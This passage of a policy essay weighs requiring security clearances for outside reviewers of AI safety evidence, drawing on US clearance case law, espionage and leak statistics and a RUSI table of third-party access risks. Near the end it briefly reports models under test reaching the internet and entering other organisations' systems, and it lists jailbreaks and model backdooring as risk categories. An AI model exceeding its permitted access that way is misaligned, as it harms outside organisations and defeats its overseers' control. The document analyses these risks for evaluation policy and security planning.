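Appeals courts have since applied *Egan* to lawsuits as well. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, separates the decision itself, which judges may not review, from the way the government reached it, which they may. Judge Amir Ali set out the main cases in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025):

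- In *Greenberg* (1993), judges could consider whether questions put to clearance holders violated their privacy and their right against self-incrimination.
- In *Rattigan* (2012), an FBI employee could sue over a claim that colleagues had knowingly supplied false information to start a review of his clearance.
- In *Lee* (2024), a Justice Department employee could not sue over the reasons for revoking his clearance, even on free-speech grounds. The court left open whether Congress could change this.

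A reviewer could therefore challenge a rule revoking the clearance of anyone who criticises the NSA's test. But the reviewer would probably lose if the agency investigated for months and then revoked the clearance over a friend in Shanghai, even if the criticism was the real reason. Many AI researchers have such foreign ties, so an agency could usually find an acceptable reason.

Naturalised citizens might have a somewhat better case if an agency had a policy of treating them worse than other citizens. In 2017 one D.C. Circuit judge wrote that courts could hear a challenge to such a policy, but he was writing only for himself.

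Courts can also act when an agency breaks its own rules. The government conceded in *Egan* that a decision might be invalid if the agency had denied the employee notice, reasons or a chance to respond. But someone who wins on this ground gets only a proper procedure, and the agency can still reach the same result.

Other courts have been just as cautious. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a suit by a former homeland security employee who said officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026).

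### The order against Chris Krebs

In 2025 President Trump withdrew clearances from several critics without following any of the usual steps. One was Chris Krebs, who had run CISA in Trump's first term and contradicted his claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. On April 9, Trump directed agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in government.

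The order also affected people who had done nothing to attract attention. In the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. The company said fewer than 10 employees had clearances and it would cooperate with a review, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* (2025). A second order that day treated another former official, Miles Taylor, and the University of Pennsylvania in the same way.

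Krebs left SentinelOne a week later to contest the investigation, according to Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025). The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’* reports that he told colleagues the fight was his, not the company's. No court appears to have ruled on the order against him.

The suspensions at SentinelOne may worry an AI evaluator more than what happened to Krebs. An evaluator with four cleared employees could have all four clearances suspended because a colleague had once angered the president. It might therefore avoid hiring anyone controversial, or ask such a person to leave.

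### The law firms and Mark Zaid

Trump also signed orders against law firms whose clients, causes or former lawyers he disliked. The orders suspended the lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Four firms sued, and between May 2 and June 27, 2025, four judges on the same Washington court struck down the orders in full.

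Each judge had to explain why *Egan* did not prevent a ruling on the clearances. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell reasoned that reviewing the policy could not draw courts into national security questions because the government did not claim a national security motive. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates accepted that he could not review an individual clearance decision but held that he could hear constitutional claims about the process.

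In the third ruling, on the firm WilmerHale, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) refused to give unlimited deference to the "broad concept of national interest". Judge Loren AliKhan then held in *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) that *Lee* did not protect a blanket revocation unrelated to security.

Mark Zaid's case is the closest to a lone reviewer's. Zaid is a lawyer who had held a clearance for more than two decades and represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. On March 22, 2025, Trump put him on a list of people whose access was "no longer in the national interest". Agencies then revoked his clearance without assessing him, and one agency refused to let him see a complaint that he had helped a client file.

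On December 23, Judge Ali ordered the government to stop enforcing the memorandum against Zaid. He found three probable violations of the Constitution:

- Trump had retaliated against Zaid for protected speech, namely his work for clients who opposed the government.
- The government had damaged Zaid's career and his reputation without giving him any hearing.
- Zaid's clients had lost the lawyer of their choice.

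A reviewer of AI safety evidence would find it harder to win on these grounds. The third finding depends on having legal clients. The second required public accusations as well as a lost clearance, so it probably wouldn't apply if the agency kept quiet. The remaining ground is retaliation, and the reviewer would have to prove the motive. Zaid could point to a president who had called him a "sleazeball" and suggested suing him for treason, but most officials are more careful about what they say.

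The ruling also protects only Zaid, although the memorandum named 14 other people (PBS, 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). The government agreed to restore his clearance while it appealed, but left open the possibility of revoking it again for new reasons (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*).

### The appeals of 2026

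The government appealed all five rulings. In March 2026 it told the D.C. Circuit it would drop the law-firm appeals, then changed its mind, and the court let the appeals continue. Three judges heard the law firms' case and Zaid's on May 14.

Abhishek Kambli, a government lawyer, told the judges that an order denying clearances "is not reviewable", even if it targeted all Asians or all Catholics (Curriden, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*, 2026). Paul Clement, representing the law firms, replied that Trump had skipped the 13-step analysis that agencies normally carry out (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026).

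Judge Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee, seemed the most sympathetic to the government. According to Law&Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'*, she asked Zaid's lawyer what would happen if a president cancelled the executive orders that set out the procedure and then made an individual decision himself. The lawyer answered that judges could still ask how the president had made the decision. If the court disagreed, a president could rewrite the rules to remove most of clearance holders' protection.

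Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a decision within weeks and quoted a lawyer who saw the clearance provisions as one of the government's best chances. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed Zaid's case as ongoing in July, and no decision appears to have been issued by early December. Zaid and the four firms have won so far, but the appeals court could still reject the reasoning behind those rulings.

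In July, the Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring the CIA and Gabbard's office to let intelligence officers appeal their dismissals over diversity work, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The case concerned jobs rather than clearances, but it shows that judges will sometimes require an internal appeal even at an intelligence agency.

### Would a reviewer soften a finding?

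These cases lend some support to an argument that clearances would give the government leverage over AI reviewers:

1. A reviewer's work depends on access.
2. The executive branch can end that access quickly and with little review.
3. The executive branch may have an interest in what the reviewer finds.
4. So the reviewer may soften the finding.

How far the first premise holds depends on how much of the work is classified. Zaid turned away many clients after losing his clearance because his whole practice involved government secrets. A METR researcher who needed a clearance only to read one annex would lose access to the annex but could continue the rest of the review.

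The cases strongly support the claim that a government can withdraw a clearance faster than a court can step in. Zaid won his injunction 276 days after Trump's memorandum, longer than the average wait for a new Top Secret clearance. A review as long as Apollo Research's four-month assignment at OpenAI would have ended well before then. Courts do little to review ordinary revocations that follow the rules, but judges have so far been willing to block openly punitive ones. A government would therefore be safer in court if it hid a punitive motive.

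Officials might care about an AI finding if it could embarrass their agency, for example by showing that the NSA's hacking test was poor. Intelligence analysts may already have been punished for an unwelcome conclusion. The Washington Post reported, as cited in the Washington Examiner's *Former CIA Director Burns accuses Trump administration*, that in May 2025 Gabbard removed two senior officials weeks after they wrote an assessment that contradicted the administration on Venezuela. Her office denied that the removals were connected to the assessment and said the two had politicised intelligence.

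There is less evidence for the final step. William Burns, who ran the CIA under President Biden, warned of a "chilling effect" on analysts, but he is a political opponent of the Trump administration and gave no examples of altered findings. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) notes that some law firms made deals with Trump instead of suing. Threats can therefore change what organisations do, but those firms stood to lose business and access to federal buildings as well as clearances, and Zaid and four firms did sue. Softened findings are also hard to detect, because outsiders never see what a nervous reviewer left out.

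The best evidence about AI reviewers comes from METR, which admitted that worry about future invitations influenced its report on OpenAI. METR was worried about developers, not clearances, but a cleared reviewer could have the same worry about the agency that can withdraw the clearance.

No AI reviewer is publicly known to have lost a clearance over a finding, but this is only slightly reassuring because few reviewers seem to have needed a clearance.

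### Political pressure without clearances

In the following three cases, the government and its allies put pressure on people and companies in AI safety by means other than clearance actions.

The first involved Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI in April 2026 and dropped him within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The department said it had picked someone else while he was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). On either account, the department could replace him without alleging any security problem.

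Critics have attacked METR over its staff's links to effective altruism and to AI companies. Besides the marriage that critics have focused on, Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well placed to judge what models can do. METR has kept working because its reviews do not depend on a government sponsor.

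The third case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded Claude from its supply chain. On September 25, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled that national security concerns justified the designation, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

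Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under another law, finding that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

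The dispute shows how much a stated security reason can help the government in court. In the clearance cases, Trump cited only the "national interest", and five judges ruled against him. The Pentagon described a specific risk and won on appeal, although it had also been arguing with the company about policy.

### Developers can end access too

Defenders of clearances can reply that reviewers already depend on developers, who can refuse to renew their contracts. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's entire October review. A developer also nearly always has a stake in what the reviewer finds, whereas the government often does not.

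Losing a developer's goodwill harms a reviewer less than losing a clearance. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so if one of them shut METR out, it could still review the other three. Losing a clearance would end a reviewer's classified work at every agency and contractor at once, and the reviewer would have to disclose the revocation on every later application.

A contract also gives the reviewer enforceable terms. It can set a minimum period of access, list the permitted reasons for ending it, and allow the reviewer to disclose that it ended. A developer that expelled a team halfway through a review would have to explain itself to customers and the press, whereas an agency can say that its reasons are classified.

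Anyone who needed both a company's logs and the NSA's results would depend on the developer's consent as well as a government clearance, because the clearance does not replace that consent.

### Possible remedies

A fixed term would make it harder for an agency to end a reviewer's access quietly. The agency could promise to sponsor the reviewer for three years and to end the arrangement early only for misconduct or a documented security concern. If the term were not renewable, the reviewer would also not have to please anyone in the final year to be renewed. But the agency could still suspend the clearance. Government contracts also usually let the government cancel for convenience, so the promise would need unusual wording.

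Having several sponsors would protect a reviewer who displeased one agency, as JASON found when it lost its Pentagon contract. But the White House could still order the head of every department and agency to withdraw the reviewer's clearance, as Trump did in the Zaid memorandum.

Agencies already have to give written reasons for a revocation. Requiring them for suspensions and denials of need-to-know as well, within perhaps 30 days, would remove the easiest way to exclude a critic. It would also create a record that a judge or journalist could compare with what the reviewer had just written. However, officials could still give a respectable reason as a pretext, and they could easily find one for a researcher with relatives in China.

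An outside appeal would be the strongest protection and the hardest to create. The UK has an independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel for officials and contractors who have exhausted their department's own procedure, but it can only make recommendations. In the US, a panel of inspectors general can review claims that an agency withdrew a clearance to punish a whistleblower, but it also can only make recommendations. Congress could make such a panel's decisions binding and let it hear claims from critics who do not legally count as whistleblowers. *Lee* does not rule this out, but the government would surely argue that the Constitution gives clearance decisions to the president.

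Sponsors could adopt an easier safeguard without new legislation by agreeing to announce whenever a reviewer loses access before finishing a report. METR already discloses whether a developer's redactions affect its conclusions, and this notice would similarly disclose the loss of a reviewer. It would not restore the reviewer's access, but it would allow readers to ask why the reviewer lost it.

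## Whether background investigations predict or prevent leaks

Clearances impose long waits and lifelong publishing limits on reviewers, and they give officials a way to punish them. These costs are worth paying only if clearances also make leaks less likely, which they could do in four ways:

| Effect | How it could prevent a leak | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Officials refuse people who would have leaked | Refused applicants leak more often than approved ones when both have similar secrets |
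| Deterrence | Cleared people fear prison or the end of their career | Leaks fall after penalties rise, among people whose access has not changed |
| Later detection | Record checks, monitoring or colleagues reveal trouble after approval | Real or staged leaks come to light sooner where these checks exist |
| Training | Briefings teach people to store secrets properly and to recognise a spy's approach | People chosen at random for training make fewer mistakes than people who miss it |

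A developer can train reviewers and log what they open without involving the government. The criminal penalties that come with a clearance apply to classified information, and most safety evidence is not classified. A clearance would mainly add screening by officials who can search police and intelligence files, so its value depends largely on whether those officials can tell who will leak.

### What adjudicators look for

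The 13 adjudicative guidelines describe behaviour and circumstances that may make someone unreliable or open to pressure. Adjudicators consider the whole person, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the applicant admitted it. They do not add up a score or estimate the chance of a leak.

Three guidelines cover allegiance and foreign ties, and another covers finances. Unpaid debts count against an applicant because they may tempt someone to sell secrets, and unexplained wealth counts because it may have come from selling them. Adjudicators can overlook debts caused by illness, divorce or losing a job if the applicant has acted responsibly since.

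Drinking is a concern if it has led to drink-driving or trouble at work, and the drug guideline covers marijuana even in states that have legalised it. The personal conduct guideline deals largely with dishonesty, so lying about an old debt can harm an applicant more than the debt itself. The remaining guidelines cover crime, sexual behaviour, psychological conditions, outside activities, misuse of computers and past mishandling of protected information.

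Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, provides the best data for comparing these guidelines with the motives of people who betrayed secrets. Her study for the Defense Department covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. She coded their motives from public sources and admits that this took subjective judgment. For the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, she recorded 134 motives:

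| Motive | Share of motives | Closest guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 28% | Financial considerations |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | Allegiance, foreign influence and foreign preference |
| Ingratiation (a wish to please someone) | 16% | Foreign influence, if that person is foreign |
| Disgruntlement | 15% | None directly |
| Recognition or ego | 13% | None directly |
| Thrills | 4% | None directly |
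| Coercion | 2% | Several, including foreign influence |

The guidelines cover money and divided loyalties well, and these make up half of the motives. Even these can be hard to spot in an application, because a greedy person may have no debts. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the 209, but her data on personal problems are incomplete.

The guidelines fit leakers less well than spies. Seven of Herbig's 209 were prosecuted for leaks, and five of those seven gave secrets to a reporter, a blogger or the website WikiLeaks. She barely mentions money in her accounts of these five. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI linguist, feared that Israel would attack Iran and blamed his own "idealism and misguided patriotism". Stephen Kim, a respected expert on North Korea, had told colleagues he was worried about leaks before he became a source for Fox News. He told the FBI that the reporter had "exploited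 my vanity".

An AI reviewer might leak for similar reasons, perhaps because they thought a developer was hiding a danger or because a journalist admired their work. Such a person could easily have good credit, no foreign relatives and a clean criminal record.

### When insiders turn

At least 138 of the 209 people in Herbig's study had a clearance when they began, so they had already passed some form of government vetting. Another 62 had none, and the status of the remaining nine is unknown. The most common method among the 62 was to rely on an accomplice who had access.

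A few people with clearances had intended harm from the start, although background investigations are supposed to stop such people. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and told him to find a government job with access to secrets. He obtained a Secret clearance at the State Department and later a Top Secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for about 30 years. Ana Montes had already trained as a Cuban agent when she began her career at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became the top analyst on Cuba.

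Background investigations sometimes prevent leaks. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 while he applied for jobs at the State Department and then the CIA. He lied about his contact with the officers during the CIA's vetting, and the FBI arrested him in 2010 before he had seen anything classified. A private employer's check would probably miss an applicant like Shriver.

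Infiltrators seem to be a small minority, though. A 2013 British government study examined more than 120 insider cases in public and private organisations. According to the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), 76% were self-initiated, meaning that people saw an opportunity once they had the job, and only 6% were deliberate infiltration. The remaining 18% probably includes staff recruited by outsiders after joining. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) adds that many of these insiders had worked for their organisation for some years before they acted.

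These figures suggest that a check before hiring cannot catch most insiders, because they do not yet intend any harm. But the 6% counts only infiltrators who got in. The study leaves out any whom vetting turned away, so the low share could mean either that few people try or that screening works. The study also covered theft and the corruption of internal procedures, not just leaks, and its private employers did not all vet staff as the government does.

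American data also suggest that outsiders start only a minority of cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders recruited or induced 14% of the insiders in a database of about 1,100. In Herbig's most recent group, 40% had been recruited, two-fifths of them by family or friends.

An insider's life often changes before the crime. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a problem such as a divorce builds for months until a smaller event, such as another lawyer's bill, pushes the person to act. She found marital problems in 20 cases and a new extramarital affair in 20, all within six months of the first offence. An investigation five years earlier could not have found these problems or affairs.

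Many outside reviewers have access for a much shorter time than employees do. METR's reviewer spent three weeks at Anthropic, so a divorce or a grudge had little time to arise between a background check and the work. A developer could therefore learn more from a recent check on a short-term reviewer than from one on a permanent employee. However, reviewers still know the secrets after they leave. Ten of the people in Herbig's study who had no current clearance relied on their memory of classified information.

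### The base-rate problem

Very rare cases are hard to find, even with a good test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. They all take a lie-detector test that the council assumes is more accurate than real ones probably are.

The examiners can set the test to be sensitive, so that it catches most spies, or strict, so that few loyal people fail. The table shows the council's results, then applies the same error rates to 200 people reviewing AI safety evidence. One version assumes that two of the 200 would leak. The other assumes one in 1,000, as in the council's example, or 0.2 leakers per group of 200. Fractions in the table are averages over many such groups.

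| Group | Setting | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |
| 200 reviewers, 2 leakers | Sensitive | 1.6 | 32 | 0.4 |
| 200 reviewers, 2 leakers | Strict | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 200 reviewers, 0.2 leakers | Sensitive | 0.16 | 32 | 0.04 |
| 200 reviewers, 0.2 leakers | Strict | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

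On the sensitive setting, a developer that rejected everyone who failed would lose about 32 honest reviewers, or 16% of a field that is already short of people. On the strict setting, it would lose about one but miss four out of five leakers.

Screening works much better if leaking is common. If one reviewer in ten would pass on commercially useful gossip, the sensitive test would flag about 45 of the 200, 16 of whom would be leakers. When leaking is rarer, the test rejects more honest people for each leaker it catches, and stealing a model's weights is presumably much rarer than passing on gossip.

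Unlike a polygraph, a background investigation can uncover specific facts, such as secret payments from a foreign government, that are much stronger evidence than a suspicious heart rate. The council thought there were good theoretical reasons to expect combining several kinds of screening to work better, but it found no serious studies of such combinations. It advised agencies that use polygraphs for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

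Before the council finished its review, Congress directed the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph programme in light of the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) describes this process.

The same arithmetic limits even an accurate clearance system. The Pentagon official quoted earlier said 98% of outcomes were favourable, which means adjudicators would refuse about 200 people in a group of 10,000. If the group contained 10 spies and adjudicators caught every one, the other 190 people refused would not be spies. Some of those refusals could be justified on other grounds, such as careless handling of documents. But if adjudicators refused four of 200 AI reviewers, probably none of the four would have leaked anything important.

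### Snowden, Teixeira and an arrest in 2025

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a huge collection of documents about surveillance. A private company, USIS, had done his latest background investigation two years earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that a government review later found serious gaps in that investigation. Investigators had not verified Snowden's account of an earlier security violation or looked closely at a trip to India that he had failed to report. They had also learned little from anyone who knew him except his mother and his girlfriend.

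Snowden's managers had seen some signs of trouble. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee reported that he had clashed with supervisors at the CIA and the NSA, and had been reprimanded about two weeks before he began downloading documents in bulk. Snowden's supporters strongly dispute the report, and quarrelling with a manager hardly proves that an employee will leak. The NSA told Congress that one colleague had typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, which let Snowden capture it. That colleague lost his clearance and resigned.

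The Justice Department accused USIS of submitting about 665,000 investigations it had not properly finished, and the company gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case. It is unclear whether Snowden's investigation was one of them. A better investigation might have raised doubts about the security violation, but adjudicators could have decided the violation was too minor to matter. Snowden said he acted because the public had a right to know about mass surveillance, and none of the 13 guidelines covers whether someone might come to think that.

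In Jack Teixeira's case, the main failure came after he was cleared. Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, got a TS/SCI clearance in 2021. His school had suspended him in 2018 after classmates heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails, and local police had refused him a firearms permit because of the incident. From 2022 he shared secrets, including documents about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord.

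Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw warning signs, but he kept his access until his arrest in April 2023. In September 2022 one of them saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put something in his pocket. The next month his superiors told him to stop searching for intelligence he did not need, and early in 2023 a colleague caught him reading such material again.

The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials. The leaks would probably have ended several months earlier if any of them had made a full report. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

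Nathan Laatsch had a Top Secret clearance and worked on computer systems in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. In March 2025, according to prosecutors, he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it classified information, explaining that he did not share the Trump administration's values. The FBI received a tip, and an agent posed as an official of that government.

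Laatsch allegedly copied secrets by hand at his desk over several days, carried the notes out and left a memory stick in a Virginia park. The FBI arrested him on May 29 after an investigation that began with a tip. Copying by hand creates no download or print record, so a developer's computer logs might not reveal a reviewer doing the same. The charges describe a change in his political views, which his original background investigation could not have predicted.

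Simple restrictions on access might have prevented more harm than better vetting in some of these cases. Chelsea Manning, who sent WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents in 2010, copied them onto discs labelled as music. Her officers had doubts about her mental state but sent her to Iraq because they were short of analysts. Herbig concludes that better information security and management would have stopped her. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* describes how David Smith used a low-level clearance in Britain to collect sensitive information he had no reason to see and passed it to Russia.

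### What continuous vetting finds

Continuous vetting should in theory catch people who become security risks after they get a clearance, because officials can learn of an arrest within days from its automatic checks. DCSA has publicised a case in which an alert revealed an attempted murder warrant for someone whose next reinvestigation was years away.

The Performance Accountability Council's figures imply about six to twelve actionable alerts a year for 200 reviewers, compared with the one or two estimated earlier for a pool of 32. Most would probably concern debts or arrests. The public figures count alerts but do not show how many led officials to a leaker or stopped a leak, so they do not measure how well the system protects secrets.

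Continuous vetting could plausibly help with spies who have money trouble, since a credit check may reveal growing debts. It would do much less against someone like Jack Teixeira, who shared documents in a private chat among friends, because such a chat does not appear in a credit report or a court file. The Pentagon had enrolled its cleared workforce in continuous vetting by the end of 2021, so the checks probably covered him while he was posting documents.

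Colleagues can see more, but they often don't report it. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment in which employees received three increasingly obvious messages based on real approaches by foreign recruiters. No more than 39% reported them. In a 1994 poll that Herbig cites, Americans were evenly split on whether to immediately report a colleague who broke security rules or first give the person a chance to stop.

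Warning signs are also much easier to recognise afterwards. *The Enemy Within?* (BaMaung, McIlhatton and colleagues, 2016) describes research in which nine out of ten insiders had shown serious problems at work, in nearly all cases between one month and four years before they acted. But it cites another finding that the vast majority of disgruntled employees never attack their employer.

The Carnegie Mellon database records signs of disgruntlement in only 4.6% of its cases. The two studies covered different kinds of insider, but the gap is so wide that it probably also reflects how hard each study's researchers looked for disgruntlement. NPSA thinks it extremely unlikely that any single indicator will ever reliably identify an insider.

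A clearance can also make its holder a target. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, a report by the country's security service (NZSIS), gives the example of a person who put themselves at risk by advertising their clearance. An AI reviewer who listed a TS/SCI clearance on a public profile would be telling foreign recruiters that they had access to both the government's secrets and the developer's.

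### The low rate of known betrayal

The best argument that clearances work is that very few clearance holders are known to have betrayed the trust placed in them. ClearanceJobs (2017) put the number of cleared Americans at more than 3 million. In Herbig's study, 37 people who began offending between 1990 and 2015 held a clearance at the time. That is about 1.4 people a year, or one in roughly 2 million clearance holders. Even if nine out of ten offenders escaped notice, the rate would be only about one in 200,000.

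This rate understates leaks to the press, because the study includes only seven people prosecuted for leaking. The Justice Department told the Federation of American Scientists that agencies referred 120 leaks of classified information to it in 2017 and 88 in 2018. If each of the 120 came from a different clearance holder, the rate for 2017 would be about one in 25,000, or roughly 80 times the rate for known espionage. Agencies do not refer every leak, so the real figure is probably higher.

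The average leak rate for all clearance holders, one in 25,000 a year, is still low, but it is a poor forecast for AI reviewers. At that rate, a group of 200 reviewers would leak about once in 125 years. But many clearance holders rarely handle anything that a journalist or a rival would want, whereas AI reviewers would work with such material every day.

A low leak rate also does not show that screening caused it. Most people entrusted with secrets may keep them whether or not anyone has investigated their finances. To measure the effect of screening, researchers would need to know how often refused applicants would have leaked, which they cannot observe because agencies don't give those applicants the secrets.

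Comparing cleared people with uncleared employees who have commercial secrets would not solve the problem. Governments watch cleared people more closely and may therefore discover a larger share of their leaks, which would make vetting look less effective than it is. Undetected leaks, however, make the clearance system look safer than it is. Montes spied for 17 years before her arrest, and a count made during that time would have listed her as a success.

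Other organisations' reluctance to discuss their own cases distorts the comparison further. DSTO's *Preventing and Profiling Malicious Insider Attacks*, an Australian defence study, notes that this reluctance is common and that most research relies on accounts written after the event. Such accounts rarely include people with the same problems who did nothing wrong. If a fifth of America's 3 million clearance holders had debt trouble, for example, that would be 600,000 people, almost none of them spies. Debt could still raise the risk, but Herbig's figure of 68 indebted offenders cannot be used to estimate by how much.

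Deterrence is just as hard to isolate. In Herbig's data, 7.4 Americans a year began spying in the 1980s, compared with 2.6 a year from 1990 to 2015. The share of offenders who avoided prison also fell, from 8% to 4%. Fear of prison may have reduced spying, but so may the collapse of the Soviet Union, the main customer for American secrets. Some people who began spying in the later period may not have been caught yet.

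Agencies could learn more from files they already have. They could mix the original investigation of each known leaker with those of 20 colleagues who did the same job and are not known to have leaked, then ask experienced adjudicators who don't know the outcomes to pick out the leaker. If the adjudicators did no better than chance, the files would contain little warning, at least about people who had already been approved. If they did much better, agencies could study what the adjudicators had noticed and look for it in new applicants. The National Research Council recommended in 2003 that an organisation with no commitment to any particular technique should run much of the research on screening, and the same would be sensible here.

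## Whether clearing reviewers lowers total leak risk

Even if adjudicators could spot every future leaker among the reviewers, safety evidence could still escape in ways that have nothing to do with a reviewer's character. There are at least six routes:

| Route | How it might happen | What a background check on the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| A disloyal reviewer | The reviewer sells the design of a monitoring system | May keep the person out |
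| A careless reviewer | The reviewer leaves a laptop on a train or sends a transcript to the wrong address | Very little, though a history of mishandling documents may show up |
| Stolen credentials | A hacker tricks the reviewer into revealing a password | Nothing |
| Access never switched off | The reviewer's account still works a year after the review | Nothing |
| The developer's own staff | An engineer takes files to a competitor | Nothing |
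| Copies held by government | Hackers or officials take the evidence from an agency | Nothing |

Arguments about vetting pay little attention to stolen credentials. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways for attackers to get into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. Hurel and colleagues give an example from August 2025, when thieves took login tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, and used them to copy large volumes of data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that had connected the chatbot. Background checks on those companies' staff would have made no difference, because the thieves used access that the companies had given to the chatbot.

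Honest reviewers can leak information without noticing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, but warns that someone who reviews several companies could carry know-how from one to another. It suggests accounts that shut off automatically and give each reviewer only the access the job requires.

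A developer's employees can take secrets too. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage, alleging that he stole details of the data centres in which the company trains its models. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded reviewers under strict enough terms could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised, and a contract could impose a similar wait on reviewers.

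AI agents could also leak evidence. Charnock and colleagues list incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models under test reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. An agent that can do this could also copy files out, and governments' background investigations don't cover agents.

### Seven risks of outside access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their May 2026 report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. They sort the security risks of third-party access into seven categories. They do not say which of these vetting could reduce, but their definitions make that fairly easy to judge:

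| Risk | Could vetting reduce it? | Does it need technical controls? | What Hurel and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: copying the weights, or imitating the model by questioning it systematically | Yes, if the thief is a reviewer | Yes | Sealed computing environments, session logs and security screening of personnel |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough about the training to build a similar model | Partly. It may exclude a spy, but an honest reviewer still remembers things | Yes | Separated systems, need-to-know approval and limits on competing work |
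| Model manipulation: adding a backdoor or removing safety controls | Partly, if the culprit is a reviewer | Yes, above all limits on who can change the model | No separate list of measures |
| Jailbreaks: getting round the model's safeguards | Partly. It may exclude someone who would misuse or sell the method | Yes | Sandboxes, time limits and agreements on disclosure |
| Accidental exposure | Hardly | Yes | Software that blocks data from leaving, and security training |
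| Credential compromise | No | Yes | Hardware security keys, monitoring for odd behaviour and checks on the evaluator's own security |
| Access persistence: access that outlasts the review | No | Yes | Automatic expiry and searches for dormant accounts |

Vetting could clearly reduce one of these seven risks and partly reduce three more, but all seven need technical controls. The recommendations include personnel screening only under model theft. Hurel and colleagues also suggest vetting third parties and setting access levels by "clearance or scope of evaluation" to prevent weaponisation (the use of a model to do real harm). They treat weaponisation as a possible result of the seven risks, and their wording leaves clearances optional.

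The ratings also depend on what the reviewer can access. For evaluation data and results, which are much of what reviewers read, Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk and credential compromise as a medium one. Vetting does little to prevent either. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, so the case for vetting is stronger for someone who can alter the weights than for someone who reads test results.

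Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Their study leaves out government evaluators, so it cannot show whether officials would keep the evidence safer. But they are clear that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

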